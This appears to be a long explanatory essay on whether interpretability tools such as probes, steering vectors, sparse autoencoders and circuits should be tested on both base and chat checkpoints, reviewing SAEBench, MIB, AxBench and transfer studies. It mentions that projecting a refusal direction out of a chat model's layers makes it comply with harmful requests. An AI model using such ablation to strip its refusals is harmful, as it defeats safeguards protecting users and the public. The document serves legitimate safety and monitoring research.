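# Should interpretability tools be tested on both base and chat models?

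## What does it mean to say that an interpretability tool works?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a machine learning model between its input and its output. A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. Interpretability tools read or change those activations. Researchers have used these tools to look for internal signs that a statement is true, switch a model's refusals on and off, and trace which parts of a network carry out a simple task.

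Most language models come in at least two versions. The base model is the network after its first and longest training, on a very large body of text. The chat model is the same network after further training as an assistant. Researchers develop many interpretability tools on base models, while the public uses chat models. Whether anyone who says that a tool works should have to show it on both depends on what "works" means. Researchers use the word for three claims that need different evidence.

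### How a base model becomes a chat model

A base model continues text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", extending what looks like a list of questions. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, for which Lambert describes three kinds of optimisation.

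Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the next-word training on examples of requests and good replies, and normally scores the model only on the replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled as better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on the pairs, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting far from where it began. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train on the pairs directly, without a reward model, and many open chat models have since used this method (DPO). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

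According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand checkable prompts. Some developers publish a checkpoint, the saved weights, after each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists four for the open model OLMo-2-7B: base, SFT, DPO and the final Instruct model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that also includes the training data for every stage.

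The amount of post-training matters for interpretability. Lambert describes an "elicitation view", in which post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. If that is right, a tool built on the base model has a decent chance of still working after post-training. But Lambert expects the view to hold only for lighter recipes. Reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base, and developers have since used far more compute for post-training. Evidence from lightly tuned models may therefore overstate how well the tools work on heavily post-trained ones.

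The training stages change very different shares of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged, and the weights that did move were spread across nearly every layer. Rounding explains some of the unchanged weights. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) estimates that an update must be at least roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to survive rounding in that format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding amplifies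 the pattern but doesn't cause it. These counts settle little for interpretability, because a chat model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning differs from its base in most of its weights, and the number of weights that moved doesn't measure how far the activations moved.

Chat models also receive input in a different format from the bare text given to base models. Developers wrap every message in a chat template, which adds special tokens (reserved symbols outside ordinary text) to mark where each turn begins and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. The activations that matter in a deployed model arise in contexts full of these tokens, but researchers who fit a tool on plain web text use no data from such contexts.

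### Four kinds of tool

Most of the tools discussed here act on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built one for sentiment. They averaged a model's activations over 50 positive film reviews and over 50 negative ones, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and classified new reviews by which side of the midpoint their activations fell on along that direction.

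A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to activations to change what the model does. Armstrong and colleagues used the same subtraction to make one for refusal from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they added it to the activations of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model refused 99% of a set of harmless requests. Projecting the direction out of every layer makes chat models comply with harmful requests.

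Probes and steering directions both require the researcher to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

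$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector. The encoder, with weights $W_E$ and biases $b_E$, turns it into a longer vector $h$, using the function ReLU to set negative entries to zero. Each entry of $h$ is the strength, on this token, of one latent, an item in the dictionary. The decoder, with weights $W_D$ and biases $b_D$, produces the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up the latents' directions (the columns of $W_D$), weighted by their strengths. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term penalises the reconstruction error, and its second penalises total latent strength, which keeps most latents at zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In a good dictionary, a person can say what a latent stands for, such as words that start with S.

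A common test of an SAE is to put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ inside the running model and see how much worse its predictions get. The resulting score is called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the untouched model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token. $H^{*}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is (2.4 − 10.0)/(2.0 − 10.0), or 0.95, so the reconstruction keeps 95% of the predictive performance that zeroing would destroy.

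A high score for reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't make the latents meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient", and point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should finish with "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that includes circuit-finding methods, score a circuit by its faithfulness:

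$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The quantity $m$ measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the alternative. The experimenter measures it with only the circuit $\mathcal{C}$ intact, with the full network $\mathcal{N}$, and with every component knocked out ($\varnothing$). A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, and in both, the checkpoint under test determines what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. A score of 0.95 on a base model can therefore represent a quite different amount of lost performance from the same score on its chat version.

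### Three claims behind one phrase

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) built truthfulness probes for, for example, three checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, namely the base model, an SFT version and the Instruct model. They gave the model four labelled examples followed by a new statement, such as one about which country a city is in, and recorded the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt in a chosen layer. The direction $t$ is the average of $h$ over true statements minus its average over false ones. The probe estimates how likely a statement is to be true as $\sigma(h^{\top}t)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They built each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

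Someone who says that this probe "works" may be making a method claim, that subtracting averages over labelled statements is a good way to get truthfulness probes. SAEBench and MIB mostly test such claims, since they rank ways of training SAEs or finding circuits. Supporting a method claim requires evidence from many models and datasets, with a new probe built each time. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) criticizes earlier researchers for training and testing their probes on the same or similar datasets, where a probe can pick up accidental features of the data.

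Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) take the objection further in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. Across 16 models, including chat variants, they found that common probing methods gave no reliable truth direction and in some settings did worse than asking the model. Their results probably differ from those of Du and colleagues partly because of the test data. Du and colleagues used statements that are plainly true or plainly false, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements about invented places, which are neither but which a two-way probe still has to label true or false. They also criticize reading only the last token, since the signal may appear earlier in the sentence.

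A claim about a method may fail on a new checkpoint even if nobody moves a tool from one model to another. The method's choice of layer, token and prompt may suit base models and fail on chat models, or chat models may leave it less to improve. DoLa, for example, contrasts the predictions of different layers to make answers more truthful, and it had earlier shown gains on a LLaMA-7B base model. When *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) retested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa's best setting gave 58% truthful and informative answers, against 59% with no intervention. This shows how a method can lose its advantage without a fault in any particular tool, but it is weak evidence about the effect of post-training, because the test had only 100 questions and the model generation changed along with the training stage.

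A built-tool claim is narrower. It is the claim that a specific vector classifies correctly on a specific checkpoint. The evidence is the probe's accuracy on fresh statements, measured on that checkpoint and in the format where people will use the probe. If the probe comes from another checkpoint, the test also needs a native tool, built on the checkpoint under test, for comparison. Post-training can directly make a built tool less accurate, because it may rotate the direction that separates true from false or shift the activations past the probe's cut-off.

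On the statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 95.91% on the Instruct model, where the Instruct model's own probe scored 94.65%. The same base probe scored only 81.06% on the base model. A tool's accuracy therefore depends on the checkpoint it is applied to, and anyone who had tested this probe only on the base model would have underestimated its accuracy on the Instruct model. Testing only on the base model can also overestimate how well a tool works on the chat model. Du and colleagues found that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to chat.

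A finding claim is about the model rather than the tool, for example that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents the truth of a statement along a single direction and that its answers depend on that direction. Probe accuracy is only part of the evidence needed. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes an earlier case in which truthfulness probes also tracked sentence length and word frequency, so a researcher has to rule out such explanations. Intervening on the direction provides further evidence. When Du and colleagues added it to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, the model's answers moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE" accordingly.

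After post-training, a finding about the base model may no longer be true of the chat model, even if the tool still works. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some language models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models tend to have one. If a chat model lacked such a direction, a low probe score would be correct. So when a probe scores lower on the chat model than on the base model, a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether the tool failed or the model changed. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent account of which claims about one model's mechanisms should hold for another, so there is little theory to help the researcher decide.

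### The two-checkpoint requirement

The proposal is that anyone who claims an interpretability tool works must test the claim on two checkpoints of one lineage, the base model and the deployed chat model that the developer trained from it. A test on some other chat model or on an intermediate SFT checkpoint would not count.

For a method claim, the requirement means building the tool from scratch on each checkpoint and reporting both results. The requirement suits method claims best because they are general, and a method that works only on base models is less useful than its inventors suggest.

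Testing a built-tool claim on both models means running one unaltered tool on both checkpoints and comparing it with a native tool on any checkpoint it wasn't built on. That makes sense for an SAE or a probe that its makers offer for a whole model family, or that they built on the base model for use on the chat model. It makes much less sense for a monitor that a company builds on its chat model and never runs on anything else, because a test on the base model would give the company no evidence about whether the monitor works.

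The requirement does not apply to a finding claim about one named checkpoint, which needs evidence from that checkpoint. But "Llama 3.1 8B" can mean either the base or the Instruct model, so a finding about "Llama 3.1 8B" with no further label is two findings, and each needs its own test.

Outside researchers also can't always test a tool on both models. For example, *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba released the chat model Qwen 3 32B without its base model, so outside researchers can test only the deployed version. With closed commercial models, they have access to neither version, and only the developer could run the test.

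## Which checkpoints do the main benchmarks test?

The main benchmarks each test mostly base models or mostly chat models. SAEBench, which ranks SAEs, and MIB, which ranks circuit-finding methods and ways of locating a single variable, run almost entirely on base models. AxBench, which compares steering methods, runs on chat models. None of them reports the same tool's score on both versions of one model. Benchmarks could test both, since researchers can download the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

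### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most researchers who proposed a new type of SAE had judged it by how well it reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. To compare the types fairly, they trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on the same 500 million tokens of text, in the same order. ReLU SAEs are the standard form given earlier. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, and BatchTopK SAEs average that number over a batch. Gated SAEs change the encoder, JumpReLU SAEs change the activation function, and P-anneal SAEs change the sparsity penalty. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones so that they learn broad concepts as well as narrow ones.

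Karvonen and colleagues trained one set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small research model, and another on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each type of SAE in three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to about 65,000 latents, and at six target sparsities, from 20 to 640 active latents per token. They also scored SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

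SAEBench has eight metrics. One, reconstruction, includes the loss recovered score. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o mini describes a latent based on passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate it. Sparse probing picks the single latent whose average activation differs most between, say, positive and negative reviews, and measures how well that latent alone sorts new reviews. The absorption metric detects cases where a latent fails to fire on an input it should cover. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may not fire on "short" because a latent for the word "short" fires instead.

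In the other four metrics, the experimenter changes latents and watches the effect:

- RAVEL swaps latent values between two cities to make the model place Paris in Japan, while it should still say that people in Paris speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier trained on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The experimenter zeroes the latents linked to gender and measures how much better the classifier then tells the professions apart.
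- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse.
- Unlearning suppresses latents that fire on text about dangerous biology, to see whether the model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest.

At the sparsities researchers normally use, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight metrics, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than some of the other SAEs. This supports the claim that, on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka training separates concepts better than the other six methods.

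Even among base models, the ranking of methods depended on the model. Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions and demographics, which the metric relies on. A base model and its chat version probably differ less than Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B do, so the ranking is less likely to reverse between them, but SAEBench has no results that would settle the question.

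Subtracting a base model's SAEBench scores from its chat version's wouldn't give a reliable comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues intended the metrics for comparing SAEs on the same model. They demonstrated the problem by training SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs for the random copy got higher TPP scores, although the copy had learned nothing. TPP measures changes in probe accuracy, and probes on the random copy started from a much lower accuracy.

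Loss recovered can also overstate how much of a model's activations an SAE captures. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, gives results for a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 12 on its page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*. The model's loss is 2.94 when it runs untouched, 3.05 with the SAE's reconstruction in place, and 12.44 with the layer's activations removed. That gives a score of 0.99, though the reconstruction explains only 75% of the variance in the activations. The score is close to perfect partly because removing a whole layer's output raises the loss so much that almost any decent reconstruction scores well. An SAE could therefore score 0.99 on a post-trained model and still miss something important in the unexplained variance.

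The tests also use plain text from web pages, product reviews, biographies, news and code. Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, were never trained on them. The scores therefore indicate little about how an SAE handles a conversation in a chat template.

### The unlearning exception

Karvonen and colleagues name the model used for the unlearning metric only as Gemma-2-2B, but Neuronpedia lists it as gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version. On the same page, the settings for automated interpretability, SCR, TPP and sparse probing all list gemma-2-2b, the base model. A SAEBench output file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also lists gemma-2-2b for sparse probing on a Matryoshka SAE. SAEBench therefore appears to test an SAE trained on the base model on the chat model for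 one metric, unlearning.

*SAE Bench* probably measured unlearning on the chat model for all the Gemma SAEs it compared. According to its package description on PyPI, each metric has a default configuration file with the settings used for the paper. If the Neuronpedia page reflects those defaults, the chat model was used for every Gemma SAE's unlearning score.

The practice goes back to Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), who applied Gemma Scope SAEs trained on gemma-2-2b to gemma-2-2b-it in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*. They used the chat model because it answered the biology questions better, and the base model's SAEs because Gemma Scope had none for the chat version. All three later worked on the unlearning metric for SAEBench. Nobody seems to have set out to test whether SAEs still work after post-training.

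The exception is easy to miss because both papers describe using only questions that "the base model" answers correctly. Here "base model" means the model before its latents are changed, which in Farrell and colleagues' experiment was a chat model.

The metric works in four steps:

1. The experimenter runs the SAE on a "forget" set of biology text and a "retain" set of Wikipedia text, and records how often each latent fires on each.
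2. Latents that fire on more than 0.1% of the retain set (1% in a looser setting) drop out. Of the rest, the experimenter takes the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the forget set.
3. Whenever one of those latents fires, the experimenter sets it to a large negative value, between −25 and −200.
4. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as US history. Among settings that keep accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99%, the best is the one with the lowest accuracy on biology.

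Neuronpedia lists an unlearning score of 0.08 for the layer-12 dictionary. A higher score means more unlearning, so 0.08 probably means that the best acceptable setting made the model miss about 8% of the biology questions it had previously answered correctly. The score might be low because the move from base to chat weakened the dictionary. But the layer matters too, since Karvonen and colleagues found that unlearning works best at earlier layers and that Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 19 score close to zero. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a native SAE for gemma-2-2b-it at the same layer, which SAEBench doesn't include.

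Farrell and colleagues checked transfer directly in one test, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction over about 409,000 tokens of web text. The loss rose by 0.8631 on the base model and 0.8860 on the chat model, and they concluded that the SAE can transfer between the two.

The two increases are within 3% of each other, but both are large. The layer-12 dictionary on Neuronpedia raises the loss by only 0.11 over about the same number of tokens. Farrell and colleagues may have found larger increases because they measured a different layer or included special tokens that SAEBench leaves out. Either way, a reconstruction that does about equally badly on both models is weaker evidence than one that does equally well. The SAE was also trained on web text, which differs from what users send the chat model.

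A second experiment is more informative about the chat model. It still used the chosen latents to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of other latents picked at random. On gemma-2-2b-it, with the base-trained SAE, this substantially reduced unlearning and did more damage to general prediction. So the chosen directions, though learned on the base model, were at least partly specific to biology in the chat model.

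Farrell and colleagues repeated the test on an older chat model, gemma-2b-it, with a native SAE they had trained themselves. Random directions worked about as well as the SAE's, so the native SAE failed a test that the transferred one had passed. This shows that training an SAE on a chat model doesn't guarantee that its directions matter in that model. It isn't evidence that transferred SAEs are better, because the two cases differ in model, layer and how the latents were chosen.

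Matryoshka SAEs lead SAEBench on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but not on unlearning, the one metric that apparently runs on a chat model. Karvonen and colleagues report that even the ReLU SAE, which does worst on most other metrics, is comparable on unlearning. The unlearning results therefore don't support the ranking that people take away from SAEBench, though the metric may be too crude to tell SAE types apart. Running the other seven metrics on gemma-2-2b-it would test directly whether the ranking holds on a chat model. According to PyPI, using a new model needs only minor changes to the code, though each extra run also takes computing time.

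### MIB

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has two tracks. One scores methods for finding circuits, and the other scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks, two of which have long been popular in the field. These are indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing the sentence about Mary and John, and adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. The other two are simple multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?") and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The variable track also uses RAVEL's questions about cities.

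*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the language models as Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. None of the names has an "Instruct" or "it" label, which under the developers' naming means they are the base versions. GPT-2 predates chat models, and its developer never released a chat version. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit and added it to the circuit track. They can check a method's answer against that circuit, but for the other models they have to rely on faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the proposed circuit alone reproduces.

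A circuit-finding method can produce circuits of any size, so MIB combines the faithfulness $f$ of many circuits into two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\rvert\,dk$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the network. MIB approximates the integrals from nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the network. Higher values are better for the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), while the best value for the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0.

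CPR and CMD diverge because a circuit can outperform the model it came from. If some components push against the right answer, a circuit that leaves them out will prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and $f$ will exceed 1. On IOI in Gemma-2, for instance, the best CPR in Arad and colleagues' results is 3.20. Such a circuit does the task well but poorly represents what the model does. An auditor looking for bad behaviour wants to find the mechanism the model uses, including its faults, so CMD is more relevant.

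Even within MIB, a method's rank can change greatly from one model to another. Isolating Path Effects, a method that scores routes through the network from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2, level with the best methods there. On the same task with Qwen-2.5, it had a CMD of 0.57, where picking components at random gives 0.72. These two models differ in far more than post-training, so we can't infer from this result how the method would do on a chat model. But the result does show that testing a circuit-finding method on one checkpoint establishes little about the method in general.

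The variable track tests a method by copying features between runs of a model. Suppose a model adds numbers by tracking whether to carry a one. The experimenter uses the method to pick the activation features that might hold that variable. They then run the model on a sum with a carry, copy those features into its run on a sum without one, and check whether the answer changes as it would if a one were carried. The score is the share of cases in which the answer changes this way.

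Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better in this test than neurons, the individual entries of the activation vector. For the multiple-choice task in Gemma-2, Arad and colleagues report that SAE features gave the predicted change in 73% of cases and neurons in 84%, when the target was the answer token and the score was averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn the relevant directions, reached 95%. Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent of a city in Gemma-2, where SAE features reached 72% at the best layer, only slightly above the 71% for neurons.

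This negative result is also a claim about methods, and the evidence for it comes from base models. Citing it against using SAEs on a chat model is an extrapolation, just as it would be to cite a positive result from base models in favor of using them.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task opened MIB to outside teams. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, and another entered two methods for locating variables. Combining several circuit-finding methods worked well. On IOI in GPT-2, a blend of four reached a CPR of 2.43, versus 2.30 for the best earlier method. Another team got very good CMD scores by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data.

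The gains on variables were larger. When the variable was a city's country in Llama-3.1, an extended version of DAS reached 70%, up from 58%. Arad and colleagues are cautious about this result because a flexible enough method can learn the variable from the training data and appear to find it in a model that doesn't use it, so the higher score may reflect the method more than the model.

The shared task kept the same four language models. Its organisers held back a private test set, including names for the IOI sentences that the teams had not seen, so a team couldn't do well by fitting its method to the examples. But every team knew which models the organisers would use and could fit its method to those. The organisers could reasonably have held back a chat checkpoint too. A top MIB score is evidence that a method finds circuits or variables well in base models, on short tasks with one right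 answer. The tasks don't include refusals, long conversations or answers that the model may have an incentive to distort.

### AxBench and the supply of dictionaries

Of the main benchmarks, AxBench tests the models closest to those people use. It covers two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its tasks come from lists of concepts attached to Gemma Scope latents, and its training data is labelled, so it can compare SAEs with methods that learn a concept's direction from examples. For steering, it also includes prompting, full fine-tuning and fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters. Among the methods that learn a dictionary of directions, only ReFT-r1, a new method that learns from labels, was competitive with fine-tuning.

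However, AxBench's test of SAEs differs between the two models. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b-it* page lists a Gemma Scope release for the tuned 9B model alongside the AxBench one, so SAEs trained on that model existed. Its *gemma-2-2b-it* page lists only the AxBench release, and Farrell and colleagues state that Gemma Scope had SAEs only for the base 2B model, so AxBench's 2B SAEs almost certainly came from the base model. If so, AxBench combines results from SAEs trained on the tuned 9B model with results from SAEs transferred from the base 2B model to the tuned one. A difference between the two sets of results could come from model size or from transfer, and AxBench has no base-model results that would help separate these effects.

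AxBench makes it less likely that MIB's finding about SAEs is an accident of using base models. MIB found SAE features unimpressive on base models, and the subtitle of AxBench's release is "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The two benchmarks use different tasks and compare SAEs with different methods, so they are not a matched pair, but SAEs lost to simpler or supervised methods both before and after post-training. The 9B results are the strongest evidence because transfer can't explain a native SAE's poor score.

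The choice of checkpoints in these benchmarks reflects the supply of public SAEs at least as much as any view about which model matters. A benchmark that compares SAEs needs either existing SAEs or the money to train them. Gemma Scope, released in 2024, made large comparisons cheap by providing SAEs for every layer of the base 2B and 9B models, with a range of sizes from 16,000 latents to a million at some layers. It offered much less for chat models, which is partly why Farrell and colleagues used base-trained SAEs instead.

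Google's *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs for a range of sizes and versions of the newer Gemma 3 family, including the instruction-tuned 4B model. It also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. With SAEs trained on a chat model, a benchmark can measure how much worse SAEs transferred from the base model perform, which SAEBench's unlearning metric could not do. MIB's circuit track could have used any open chat model even without these releases, because finding a circuit doesn't require SAEs or transcoders.

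The table sets out what a top score on each benchmark supports.

| Benchmark | Checkpoints | Base or tuned | Claim that a top score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench, metrics other than unlearning | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, plus Gemma-2-9B for Gemma Scope SAEs | Base | Method claim: this way of training SAEs works well on base models and plain text |
| SAEBench, unlearning | Apparently gemma-2-2b-it, with SAEs trained on gemma-2-2b | Tuned, with transferred SAEs | Built-tool claim: this base-trained SAE can suppress biology answers in the chat model |
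| MIB | Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small and a model with a known circuit | Base, apart from the purpose-built model | Method claim: this method finds circuits or variables in base models on short tasks |
| BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task | MIB's four language models | Base | The same method claim as MIB |
| AxBench, 2B | gemma-2-2b-it | Tuned, almost certainly with transferred SAEs | Method claim about steering a chat model; for SAEs, it also depends on transfer |
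| AxBench, 9B | gemma-2-9b-it | Tuned, with native SAEs available | Method claim about steering a chat model |

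## Do sparse autoencoders trained on a base model work on its chat version?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat model's activations about as well as SAEs trained on the chat model do. They are much less dependable at isolating a particular concept, such as refusal, which is what a safety researcher normally wants from an SAE. Some of that weakness comes from the text used to train the SAE, and a test that only swaps the base model for the chat model would miss that cause.

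### Swapping SAEs between checkpoints

The basic experiment is to train one SAE on the base model and another on its chat version, at the same layer and on the same text, then run both on the chat model. In 2024, researchers did this for Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B, at a middle layer of each. They trained every SAE on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and tested it on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the same collection, without a chat template.

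On Mistral and Qwen, the base and chat SAEs were nearly interchangeable. Mistral's chat version had almost the same loss with the base SAE as with its own, although the base SAE used more active latents per token. Loss recovered is insensitive to small differences here too, because the chat model's loss rose from 1.70 to 10.37 when the layer was zeroed. Both SAEs reconstructed activations less well on about 50 instructions and the chat model's answers to them, but the base SAE still roughly matched the chat SAE.

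The researchers also left out the activations that transferred worst, less than 1% of the total. A few tokens, mostly newlines and the marker that opens a text, have activations far larger than the rest. An SAE trained on one checkpoint reconstructed these activations very badly in the other, and the errors spread through the rest of the computation. Post-training probably contributed by changing which tokens have extreme activations. In the Qwen base model, every outlier was the opening marker, but in the chat version 71% of outliers were other tokens among the first ten. Leaving these activations out could matter for chat models because chat templates contain many markers and newlines.

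Transfer failed on the first Gemma 2B even with the outliers removed. The researchers attributed this to an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights. That is plausible, but it rests on one failed pair, and weight differences are only an indirect measure of how much activations have changed.

A follow-up measured the activations directly and ran public SAEs for the Gemma and Mistral base models on versions fine-tuned for Python code and for maths. The average cosine similarity between base and fine-tuned activations (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was close to 1 for Mistral but 0.66 for Gemma. The Mistral SAE still worked, adding only 0.16 to the loss. The Gemma SAE's added loss rose from 0.51 on the base model to 4.21 on the code version, and its explained variance fell from 0.97 to about −10. A negative value means that the SAE did worse than always guessing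 the average activation. The code version was tuned from the chat version, so these figures overstate the damage from chat training alone.

Even so, about 10% of the Gemma latents in the sample fired similarly on both models, with a correlation above 0.8. Some latents can stay usable even when the SAE as a whole no longer reconstructs anything. The failure doesn't seem to apply to all Gemma models, since Farrell and colleagues found nearly equal increases in loss on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2.

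### How much of the loss comes from the checkpoint?

Moving an SAE from a base model to a deployed chat model changes both the model and the text the model processes. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured the two changes separately on six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens of pretraining-style text, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. They then ran each base SAE on the base model with pretraining-style text, on the base model with chat conversations, and on the chat model with the same conversations.

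Switching the base model's input from pretraining-style text to conversations raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. So around two thirds of the increase appeared before the switch to the chat model. The split could depend on the order of the two switches, but this comparison can't show whether it does, because it didn't include a run with the chat model on pretraining-style text.

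The Qwen2.5 models showed very little deterioration of either kind. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's pretraining data, which already contained many conversations. If they are right, good transfer on Qwen may not predict good transfer on models whose pretraining data contained few conversations.

They also trained native SAEs on the chat models, using conversations, and the transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than these. The true loss from transfer could be larger, because the native SAEs had only a quarter as many training tokens, or smaller, because they had the advantage of training on conversations. A base-model SAE trained on conversations would have been a fairer comparison.

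How well an SAE transfers also depends on the depth of the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from text with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained one SAE on the base version and one on the instruction-tuned version with identical settings, so only the checkpoint differed. They then inserted both into the tuned model at six layers.

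At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two SAEs behaved almost identically, both on ordinary text and when the model was responding to instructions. But at layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned SAE when the model was responding to instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model's deepest layer lacks directions that the tuned model uses to follow instructions.

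This is one model of an unusual type, so the exact layer may differ in ordinary chat models. But the pattern fits earlier research on fine-tuning, which often found the largest changes in upper layers. The more reassuring studies would not have detected a failure confined to the last layers, because the 2024 swaps used middle layers and Galichin and colleagues stopped roughly three quarters of the way through the model.

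### How a good average hides a missing concept

Explained variance and loss recovered are averages over tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with safety. Suppose a concept accounts for 20% of the variance in activations, but only on one token in a thousand. If an SAE loses the concept completely, and variance is similar across tokens, its overall explained variance falls by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to notice in a benchmark score.

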